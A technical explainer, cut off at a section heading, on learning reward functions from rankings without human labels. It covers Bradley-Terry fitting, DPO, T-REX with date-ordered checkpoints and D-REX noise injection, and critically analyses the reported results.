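# Learning preferences from a learner's own trajectories without human preference labels

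## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why one might do without human labels

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and shifts its behaviour towards higher scores. The scores come from a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple reward function computed from the robot's sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

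One way to get a reward function is to learn it from comparisons. People pick the better of two pieces of behaviour, and a model learns to score behaviour in a way that agrees with their picks. Since 2019, a smaller line of research has tried to get the comparisons without asking anyone, by using the behaviour of a system or person that is improving at the task. If later attempts tend to be better than earlier ones, researchers can rank them by date alone. If someone's way of playing changes from one week to the next, the change is also evidence of what they are trying to achieve.

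*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) gives an everyday example that introduces most of the vocabulary. Alice's grandfather teaches her a traditional Japanese board game. Her French friend Bob shares no language with either of them, so he can only watch as Alice practises until she beats her grandfather. A *trajectory* is the record of one game, listing the positions on the board (the states) in order, usually with the moves (the actions) that Alice chose. Her *policy* gives the probability of each move in each position. A *reward function* assigns a number to each position or move, say 1 for capturing a piece and 0 otherwise, and the *return* of a game is the sum of those numbers. Alice is the *learner* and Bob is the *observer*. He sees the moves but not the rewards, and he wants to work out what counts as playing well, ideally accurately enough to beat both of them.

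### Working backwards from behaviour

Bob's problem is a variant of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where the observed behaviour is optimal. Their main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including Alice's. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same expert behaviour, and no number of comparisons can distinguish two that rank all trajectories in the same order. This ambiguity does not matter if one only wants a good policy and all the remaining candidates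 lead to the same optimal policy.

Researchers usually add a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes two. Maximum-margin methods look for a reward that separates the optimal policy from suboptimal ones, and maximum-entropy methods choose the reward that adds the fewest assumptions beyond the demonstrations. Another approach is to observe the expert in a different environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results that, for experts who keep some randomness in their choices, two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. Bob would have to see Alice play with the same scoring on a board where the pieces move differently.

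*Reward shaping* produces a common family of indistinguishable rewards. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a weight that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that no other change does so in every environment, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. Suppose Alice adds a bonus to her reward on entering a strong position and subtracts it on leaving. Her best strategy stays the same, so Bob cannot detect the bonus by watching her follow it.

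Another difficulty is that the result depends on how good the expert is. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, could guarantee a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward, even when their algorithm never recovers that reward. This is enough when the expert is good, but a poor expert limits how well the learner can do. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, objected that the usual methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear near-optimal, which ties the result to the demonstrator's level. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, explain that methods that fit by maximum likelihood tend to give higher reward to whatever the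 demonstrator does often, good or bad. For example, if Alice spends her first week of play bringing out her strongest piece too early, Bob will conclude from watching her that doing so is the goal of the game.

Poor experts are not unusual. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that people are often still learning while a system collects data on them. In their example, a film viewer tries a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are the favourite. A recommender that treats each early choice as a considered one misjudges the viewer's taste.

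Kim and colleagues address this by setting an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal performance, and keeping only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Someone has to supply those limits, though, whereas a comparison only requires knowing which of two trajectories is worse.

### From comparisons to a reward function

The link between a comparison and a reward function is nearly always the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ depends only on the difference between their returns, $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, through the logistic function:

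$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The reward function is a neural network that gives a number for each state. Adding up these numbers along each of the two trajectories gives two sums, which go into the formula. The *cross-entropy loss* for the pair is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the formula gives to the recorded preference label. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over all pairs.

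If the network assigns returns of 3 and 1 to two games, the difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the first is better is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 0.88. If the label also marks the first game as better, the loss is $-\ln 0.88 = 0.13$, and training changes the network little. If the label marks the second game as better, an outcome to which the network gave a probability of only 0.12, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two returns strongly towards each other.

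Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 103 and 101 would give the same figures. The overall level of the reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread. Some versions add a temperature. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference by a temperature that is higher for noisier judges. A temperature of 2 lowers the predicted probability for the same pair of games from 0.88 to 0.73.

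Comparisons rule out the all-zero reward, which predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair, at a loss of 0.69 each. Brown and colleagues note that a single pair of trajectories with unequal ranks is enough to exclude it. However, comparisons do not remove all ambiguity about the reward. Kim and colleagues construct data sets on which their own method gets arbitrarily close to a correct reward, while a reward fitted to rankings with a Bradley-Terry model still rates the truly optimal policy as suboptimal by a fixed amount.

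### Christiano and colleagues' human annotators

The historical model for this approach is a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, in which three processes ran side by side. In the first, the policy acted in its environment and improved by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the current reward estimate in place of a true reward. In the second, the system cut clips of one to two seconds from the resulting trajectories and showed them in pairs to a person, who could prefer one, call them equal or decline to compare them. In the third, the system fitted the reward estimate to all the labels so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy then trained on the new estimate and produced new behaviour for the person to judge.

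Several details of the system accounted for human error and limited time. The loss included a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference between clips is large. The system trained several reward networks at once and had people compare the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. It used comparisons rather than scores because people gave more consistent answers that way. Bewley and colleagues cite psychological evidence for the same point, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of remembering an absolute scale as it drifts.

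The team used few labels. With 700 labels per task, the system nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 labels, it learned substantially on most of seven Atari games, but on Qbert it never got past the first level with human feedback. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 labels in under an hour, though no reward function existed for that behaviour. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task. The team estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

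The need for labels throughout training is a better argument for doing without the annotator than their cost. In the 2017 results, the labels cost only $36, though an untrained contractor could judge those clips at a glance, and comparing two long documents would cost more. When the team collected all labels at the start of training, the reward estimate captured only part of the task, because the policy soon reached situations that no one had judged. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The annotator therefore has to stay available for as long as the policy keeps changing. Brown and colleagues object to this need for thousands of labels and constant supervision during training.

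Sometimes there is also no one to ask for labels. Bob cannot question Alice, and a company watching a rival's product improve cannot question the rival.

Doing without human labels also has a drawback, because people can give guidance that a record of someone else's learning lacks. In the Ant task, which has a four-legged robot walk, human feedback did clearly better than labels computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent outperformed one trained by the same algorithm on the real score.

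### The reward inside a language model

For a language model, the trajectory is a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the standard method once followed the 2017 recipe: collect comparisons, fit a reward model, then train by reinforcement learning. The last step also penalises the model for drifting from its *reference policy*, the model as it stood before this stage of training, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that this penalised problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. One can solve that equation for the reward instead, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. The rescaling term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts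 the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\hat r$ is the *implied reward*, which is $\beta$ times the *log-ratio*. The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that training has made twice as likely has an implied reward of 0.07, and one it has made half as likely has an implied reward of −0.07. The predicted probability that the first is preferred to the second is 0.53.

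DPO still needs preference labels, but it is relevant here because its second equation computes a reward from two policies, one from before training and one from after. This reward is exact only if the trained policy is the optimal solution to the penalised problem. Even then, the equation does not determine any term that depends only on the prompt, much as shaping leaves a function of the state undetermined.

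### Two substitutes for the annotator

A learner's improvement can replace human labels in two ways. The simpler is to rank its trajectories by date. Bob assumes that Alice's games from the third week are better than those from the first, labels each pair accordingly, and fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry loss as he would with human labels. He needs only the positions and the dates. He goes wrong if Alice has a bad week, or if something unrelated to her skill changed over the three weeks. Brown and colleagues tested this form of ranking with their algorithm T-REX.

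Bob can instead infer the reward from Alice's policy updates, an approach Jacq and colleagues introduced as "Learning from a Learner". He compares how Alice plays a given position now with how she played it last week, and asks what reward would have made that change an improvement. If she has stopped advancing a certain piece, then advancing it probably lowered her reward. Bob can thus learn what to avoid from the mistakes she abandons, which a flawless expert would never make. He can learn more per game this way than from a ranking, because the method assigns credit to single moves. But he also needs the probabilities of her moves, or good estimates of them, and an assumption about the rule she uses to turn experience into a new policy.

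Both methods depend on a goal that already exists. Alice improves because she loses to her grandfather when she plays badly, and whatever Bob infers comes from that feedback.

It also matters whether the improvement is another agent's or the system's own. Bob watches Alice, so he has to estimate her policy from a limited number of games, and he can't see her reward. But a system can also use its own past, for instance the *checkpoints* that engineers save as copies of a model during training. Jacq and colleagues list both uses in slides on their method: watching an agent whose rewards are hidden, and having built a series of increasingly good policies oneself. A system that works from its own checkpoints can compute its earlier and later probabilities exactly, but it has no independent learner to observe. If an earlier stage of training rewarded the wrong thing, the later checkpoints are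 better at the wrong thing, and ranking by date will place them higher.

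## Ranking trajectories by when in training they were produced

In simulated control tasks, nearly all the evidence that the order in which trajectories were produced can replace human labels comes from one experiment in a 2019 paper by Brown and colleagues. Their algorithm, Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), accepts a ranking from any source, and in most of their tests they ranked trajectories by their true returns. For this experiment, they took the trajectories from three robot tasks, ranked them by the order in which a learner had produced them, and ran the algorithm again.

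### From a ranked list to a new policy

T-REX starts from a list of trajectories ranked from worst to best. It needs only observations, such as the state of a simulated robot or the screen of a video game, and not the actions or any measure of how much better one trajectory is than the next. It first fits a reward network to the ranked list, then trains a new policy with the network's output as its reward.

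The lists are short, with 9 to 40 trajectories for the robots and 12 for each Atari game, so T-REX trains on pairs of segments. It picks two trajectories at random and cuts a segment of equal length from each, 50 time steps for the robots. It then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the two segments, labelling the one from the higher-ranked trajectory as preferred. Nine trajectories form only 36 pairs, but any two trajectories of 1,000 steps contain about 900,000 pairs of 50-step segments. The team sampled 5,000 segment pairs for training.

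Cutting trajectories into segments makes some labels wrong even when the ranking is right. Suppose one robot runs fast for 800 steps and then spends 200 on its back, while another shuffles forward the whole time. The first may well have the higher return, but then a segment from its last 200 steps is also labeled better than a segment of the other robot shuffling forward. T-REX relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones like this.

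For Atari, the team required the segment from the better game to start no earlier than the one from the worse game. This worked better than choosing segments at random, probably because it avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the late stages of a bad one. It also encourages a reward that rises as a game goes on. *Rank2Reward* (2024) relies entirely on order within a single demonstration. It learns to sort the frames by time, and assumes that the demonstration is optimal and makes steady progress towards the goal. Ranking trajectories by when in training they were produced needs neither assumption, since it compares whole attempts by a learner that may be bad at the task.

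In the robot experiments, the team fitted five reward networks, each to its own random sample of pairs, to limit overfitting. They divided each network's output by its standard deviation, averaged the results, and added a standard penalty for large joint forces. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward. The team then trained a new policy on this total reward with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

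The reward stays fixed from this point on. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises T-REX for this because the new policy can reach states that none of the demonstrations contain. The paper's own method keeps adjusting its scoring model during reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues ran into the same problem when they collected all their labels at the start.

### Why the new policy can beat the best trajectory

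Imitation methods train a policy to reproduce the demonstrations, so nothing in the training pushes it to do better than they do. A reward fitted to a ranking has to capture what distinguishes the good trajectories from the bad ones. That quality may keep increasing beyond the best trajectory, so a policy trained on the reward could outperform it.

Suppose three robots run at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and the list ranks the faster ones higher. A reward equal to forward speed gives 50-step segments totals of 50, 100 and 150, which agrees with every pair. The same reward gives 300 to a segment at 6 metres per second, so reinforcement learning will push the policy towards that speed, although no robot on the list reached it. But a reward that rises up to 3 metres per second and then stays flat fits the three pairs equally well, and it adds nothing for going faster. Which of the two a network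 learns depends on how it generalises, so one has to check the learned reward.

Brown and colleagues compared predicted and true returns on trajectories far better than any in the ranked list. The two agreed well for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and Hopper, a one-legged one, but less well for the four-legged Ant. Using the worst nine HalfCheetah trajectories, the best of which covered 12.5 units of distance, T-REX produced a policy that covered 46.9. A policy trained on the true reward covered 199.1. The T-REX policy crawled faster than the robot in the demonstrations but did not find the upright gait that the learner discovered later.

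Given the true ranking of its 12 demonstrations, T-REX scored higher than the best of them in seven of eight Atari games, and more than twice as high in four. These scores come from the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the score. The team covered the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network could not read them.

On Hero, a maze game with several objectives, T-REX scored 0, against 13,235 for the best demonstration. On Pong it did slightly better than the demonstrations, but its learned reward favoured long games in which neither side won by much. The rule about later segments may have contributed to this, as may the team's decision to scale the Atari rewards to between 0 and 1, which meant that every extra frame of play added to the total. On Q\*bert the predicted returns tracked the true ones poorly, yet the policy scored 32,346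 against a best demonstration of 800. PPO had found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed, so a high score is weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

Results were similar when T-REX learned from recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. It beat the best player in three of five games, scoring 20,000 on Video Pinball against the player's 4,210. On Montezuma's Revenge, another maze game, it scored 0, while the best player scored 2,600.

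Tien, He and colleagues (2022) systematically studied failures of this type in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Optimising an incorrect learned reward drives the policy away from the data used to fit that reward, into regions where the predicted reward is high and the true reward is low. Noisy preferences make this worse, as do irrelevant features that correlate with the ranking.

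Even a list of correct comparisons can produce the wrong reward. Kim and colleagues prove this with a choice among three actions, of which only the first earns anything. One demonstrator always takes the first action. Two others take it, say, 5% of the time and otherwise take the second. The last always takes the third. The data contain three comparisons, which correctly rank each of the first three demonstrators above the last. If the rewards have to be non-negative and add up to 1, putting everything on the second action gives a total loss of 1.35, while the correct answer, putting everything on the first, gives 1.65. The second action gives the lower loss because it appears in two of the three comparisons.

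This example leaves out the comparisons between the first demonstrator and the two mixed ones. Adding them reverses the result, giving the correct reward a loss of 2.30 and the wrong one a loss of 3.90. A complete date ordering would include those pairs if the learner had gone on to master the first action. If the record ends while the learner still mostly takes the second action, the remaining pairs favour that action, and a policy trained on the fitted reward will keep taking it.

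### The test with date order

For each robot, Brown and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on the true reward for 500 training steps. They saved a checkpoint every 5 steps and recorded one trajectory of 1,000 time steps from each. They sorted the trajectories by true return and kept only the worst, in overlapping sets they called stages. HalfCheetah's three stages contained the worst 9, 12 and 24 trajectories, Hopper's the worst 9, 12 and 18, and Ant's two the worst 12 and 40. For the date-order test, they used the same sets but ranked the trajectories in each by timestamp.

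The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the distance travelled. The last column is for GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy to make its behaviour hard for a classifier to distinguish from the demonstrator's.

| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, date order | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 ± 1.0 | 46.9 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 4.5 | 7.4 ± 4.1 |
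| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 ± 0.6 | 61.6 ± 11.0 | 54.9 ± 2.3 | 8.4 ± 3.4 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 ± 8.2 | 143.4 ± 3.8 | 154.7 ± 57.4 | 26.3 ± 12.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 ± 0.0 | 15.1 ± 3.2 | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 8.1 ± 3.3 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 ± 0.1 | 10.1 ± 1.7 | 11.4 ± 0.6 | 11.0 ± 2.4 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 ± 1.6 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 11.2 ± 0.6 | 12.6 ± 3.7 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 4.9 ± 2.9 | 5.6 ± 5.9 | 1.0 ± 2.1 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 ± 22.1 | 7.3 ± 2.5 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 5.8 ± 4.1 |

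Ranking by date beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight stages, the same seven as the true ranking. Its average was higher than the true ranking's in four stages and lower in four. The paper calls the results comparable on most stages, which seems fair for HalfCheetah but is less fair for Hopper, where ranking by date covered only about 70% of the true ranking's distance in stages 1 and 3. The gap in stage 3 is several times the spread of either result.

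The most impressive result, an average of 154.7 on HalfCheetah stage 3, has a standard deviation of 57.4, compared with 3.8 for the true ranking. Some of those policies must have run much further than others, so the higher average does not show that date order is the better ranking. On Ant stage 1, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. On Ant stage 2, date order failed almost completely, but the true ranking also failed badly, so the order of the trajectories cannot be the main cause.

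The spreads also don't include variation between learners. Each comes from 25 trials (five PPO runs with five test trajectories each), but all the demonstrations for a task came from the training of one learner. A second learner that improved less steadily might have given quite different results.

The paper states that the date-order policies outperformed GAIL and the other imitation baseline in every case except Ant stage 2, but on Hopper stage 3 it reports an average of 12.6 for GAIL and 11.2 for date order. This difference matters little for comparing the methods, because it is well within GAIL's spread and GAIL had the advantage of seeing the demonstrator's actions. Hopper stage 2 is also close to a tie, however, so date order was clearly ahead of GAIL in fewer stages than the text suggests.

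The experiment also used reward information. The team chose the trajectories for each stage by their true returns, which an observer who knew only the dates could not do. Such an observer could take the first 24 checkpoints instead of the worst 24. The two sets would probably overlap considerably, but nobody tested this. Selecting by return may have made the task harder in places, because the worst trajectories include any late ones that went badly, and ranking by date puts those near the top. The observer was also given the penalty on joint forces, another piece of outside knowledge, instead of having to learn it.

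The learner also trains on the true reward. This is part of the design, but someone with a task that has no reward would first need a learner that was improving at it for some other reason.

### How many wrong pairs T-REX tolerates

Ranking trajectories by date can work even if some pairs are in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues tested how many errors T-REX tolerates by starting with the Hopper stage 1 trajectories in their true order and swapping randomly chosen neighbours. They ran T-REX nine times at each noise level, and it performed reasonably well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Hopper stage 1 has nine trajectories, which form 36 pairs, so T-REX tolerated about 5 wrong pairs. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, of which 15% is about 10.

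Swapping neighbours is a mild error because it mostly confuses trajectories of similar quality. Date order can produce more severe errors. Suppose a learner's performance collapses just before the last of 12 checkpoints, making the final trajectory the worst. Date order then ranks it best, so all 11 of its comparisons are wrong. These make up 17% of all pairs, and several rank the final trajectory above much better ones. The Hopper test is a poor guide to how T-REX would perform with such a ranking.

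The team also collected human rankings of the Atari demonstrations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read a short description of each game, watched pairs of videos and picked the better performance. Each pair got six answers, and the majority answer became the label. The team dropped ties and pairs for which most workers were unsure, leaving 54 to 59 labels per game.

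| Game | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 58.6% | 24 of 58 | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 20 of 54 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 14 of 58 | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13 of 58 | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 79.6% | 11 of 54 | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 11 of 56 | 600 | 747 | 655 |
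| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 9 of 59 | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 7 of 59 | 32 | 221 | 253 |

The paper's text gives an accuracy range of 63% to 88%, which leaves out Enduro at 58.6%. The wrong labels did the most damage in Enduro, where the policy's score fell from 587 points to practically none. But accuracy does not predict the outcome well in the other games. Beam Rider lost nothing with 20 of 54 labels wrong, while Pong lost most of the gain from the true ranking with 11 wrong. The score on Q\*bert doubled, which may depend more on how well PPO exploited the trick at the edge of the board than on the labels. T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games with crowd labels and in seven with the true ranking. The 15% limit from Hopper is evidently not a general rule for other tasks.

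The team considers these accuracies a lower bound on what people can do, because the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random. It did not test date order on Atari, so the table does not show whether ranking by date would have been more accurate than the workers.

The crowd experiment also shows that ranking trajectories by when they were produced saves little labour in this setting, since T-REX needs at most 66 comparisons to rank 12 trajectories. An earlier method that combined demonstrations with preference labels used 3,400 labels during training. T-REX scored higher on three of the seven games on which both were tested, despite having much worse demonstrations. If a competent judge is available, it is probably better to collect the 66 comparisons.

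### How far apart the checkpoints should be

When trajectories are ranked by when they were produced, the share of pairs in the wrong order depends on how much the learner improves between checkpoints relative to how much its results vary between attempts. Suppose a learner's average return rises by 1 point per training step, and individual trajectories scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between two trajectories then has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28 points. If the checkpoints are 5 steps apart, a trajectory from the later of two neighbouring checkpoints is better by only 5 points on average, and is worse 43% of the time. The first and last of 12 such checkpoints are 55 steps apart, and only about 3% of pairs drawn from them are in the wrong order.

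Averaging over all 66 pairs gives the error rate of the whole list. The second column of the table below is for a learner that improves at a constant rate, and the third is for one that stops improving at step 110.

| Steps between checkpoints | Wrong pairs, steady improvement | Wrong pairs, no improvement after step 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 13% | 13% |
| 20 | 5% | 19% |
| 50 | under 1% | 33% |

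Wider spacing helps as long as the learner is improving. Once the learner plateaus, the later of two trajectories is as likely to be worse as better, so wide spacing fills the list with pairs whose labels are effectively random. In this example, a spacing of 10 steps is the best of the four choices if learning stops at step 110, but the second worst if learning continues. The error rate somewhat exaggerates the harm because many of the mislabeled pairs have nearly equal returns. Their labels provide little information, and their effects tend to cancel out over many pairs.

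In the robot experiments, checkpoints were only 5 training steps apart. By the paper's figures, that is 640 simulation steps, fewer than the 1,000 in a single recorded trajectory. Brown and colleagues do not report how often ordering by date ranks a pair wrongly, so it is hard to tell whether the weaker Hopper results come from wrongly ranked pairs or from something else.

For Atari, they usually spaced checkpoints 50 training updates apart, but only 5 apart on Seaquest because PPO quickly found a good policy there. On Enduro, they started at step 3,100 because PPO didn't score until after step 3,000. These choices are sensible, but they all require access to the score. Someone who knew only when each trajectory was produced would not know that PPO made no progress in the first 3,000 steps of Enduro, and would rank thousands of equally bad attempts as steady improvement.

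A different problem arises at the end of training, when a checkpoint can be better by one measure and worse by another. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) examines checkpoints of robot policies trained on demonstrations, before further training by reinforcement learning. An earlier checkpoint led to better results after reinforcement learning than later ones did, even though the later ones had higher average task success. The later checkpoints had increasingly fitted their training data. Ranking by date would have placed the later checkpoints higher, which is right for using the policy as it is but wrong for training it further.

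### Where later versions get their rankings

The 2019 experiment appears to remain the only direct test of date order with T-REX in control tasks. Follow-up work kept the loss function but took its rankings from other sources. D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), generates its ranking by adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator's policy. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) adopts T-REX for software agents in companies and describes its input as noisy rankings, such as pairwise preferences or ratings on a scale. *Imitating the Imperfect* lists reliance on experts for rankings as one of T-REX's drawbacks, which overlooks the date-order variant.

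In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) at the games company Electronic Arts combine T-REX with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without new interaction. They present the method as learning from human preferences, but in their experiments they ranked trajectories automatically by the total reward recorded in the data and left tests with people to future work. Their data for a 3D game came from the stored experience of an agent in training. This data would have suited a test of ranking trajectories by when they were produced, but they ranked it by reward as well.

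Their results do bear on how many trajectories a ranking needs. On 12 standard sets of robot data, training with the true reward gave an average score of 82.7, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. A reward learned from a ranking of every trajectory gave 80.0, and one learned from a ranking of a random 5% gave 80.3. The paper's headline average is higher, at 84.8, because it uses the best of four such percentages for each data set, and choosing the best again requires knowing the true score. If 5% of the trajectories is enough, an observer with a long record of a learner could discard most of it and keep only checkpoints that are far apart, where date order is most likely to be right.

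## Rankings made without a record of learning

Ranking attempts by date requires recordings of a learner that was improving, and many collections of behaviour have none. A robotics team may have five demonstrations of roughly equal quality, or videos of experts who mastered the task years ago, with no early attempts to rank below later ones. The team can create worse attempts by imitating the demonstrator and then degrading the imitation. It can also rank moments within a single attempt, because someone who knows how to do a task is usually closer to finishing it at the end than at the start.

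### Adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator

D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), the algorithm in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, starts with *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It then records runs of this clone at many noise levels between 0 and 1. At a level of 0.25, for instance, the clone takes a uniformly random action on a quarter of its steps and its predicted action on the rest. D-REX ranks every run above all those with more noise. T-REX then fits a reward to the ranking, and PPO trains a new policy on that reward.

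The team generated 100 runs for each task, using 20 noise levels with five runs each for the simulated robots and five levels with 20 runs each for Atari. A single HalfCheetah demonstration of 1,000 steps thus yields 4,750 ranked pairs without human judgment.

Ranking trajectories by date can fail because a learner's performance sometimes gets worse for a while. D-REX instead ranks them by how much noise the engineers added to a clone of the demonstrator. It assumes only that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the clone worse. The paper proves that average returns follow the expected order with high probability. In its tests on two robots and seven Atari games, returns fell almost steadily as noise increased, until they matched random play.

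D-REX can detect only the demonstrator's random mistakes. In her first week, for example, Alice had a habit of bringing out her strongest piece too early. Once she drops the habit, ranking her games by date puts the games that show it near the bottom. A clone of her first-week play has the habit too, and adding noise makes it rarer. The habit would therefore be most common in D-REX's top-ranked games, and D-REX would learn to reward it. The ranking also goes only as high as the clone's level of play, which is usually about that of the average demonstration, while a learner's record may go much higher. Unlike T-REX, D-REX also needs the demonstrator's actions.

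### The condition for beating the demonstrator

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* also gives a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward is certain to beat the demonstrator. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The condition is

$$J^* - J_D > d + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

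Here $J^*$ is the expected discounted return of the best possible policy and $J_D$ is the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. The largest error of the learned reward in any state is $e$. The term $d$ is the largest gap between the new policy and the optimal policy in the discounted total of any one feature. The left side is how far the demonstrations' average return falls below the best possible return, and the right side is the most that the two kinds of error can reduce the new policy's return.

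With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. If the learned reward is off by at most 0.01, the second term is 2. If it can be off by 0.1, the term is 20. With $d = 3$, the guarantee covers demonstrators who fall more than 5 points short of optimal in the first case, but only those more than 23 points short in the second. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward. A policy may well beat the demonstrator even when the condition fails.

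Rankings are not part of the condition, but they make $e$ smaller by excluding wrong rewards. The paper shows that if comparisons cut the space of possible weights at random, $k$ of them leave a fraction $1/2^k$ of it, so seven are enough to exclude 99%. It acknowledges that drawing such comparisons is infeasible in practice and proposes noise as a heuristic substitute. The 4,750 pairs from one noisy clone probably contain much of the same information, so their number is a poor measure of how much ambiguity they remove.

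### Results by task

The demonstrations came from partially trained PPO agents. The D-REX figures below are the best of three training runs, each averaged over 20 test trajectories.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Clone | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 |
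| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The HalfCheetah result is the most striking, because the clone at the top of the ranking scored much lower than the demonstration it came from, yet the final policy outscored the clone by several times that gap. The Hopper result is less convincing, because D-REX averaged 2,072 with a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL did better. On Q\*bert the policy exploited a loophole in the game, as the T-REX policy had.

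On Pong, D-REX did worse than the clone. The team also trained agents on a reward of 1 for every step survived, to see whether D-REX had learned more than a bonus for staying alive. D-REX beat those agents in every game except Pong.

### Fitting a curve to the damage

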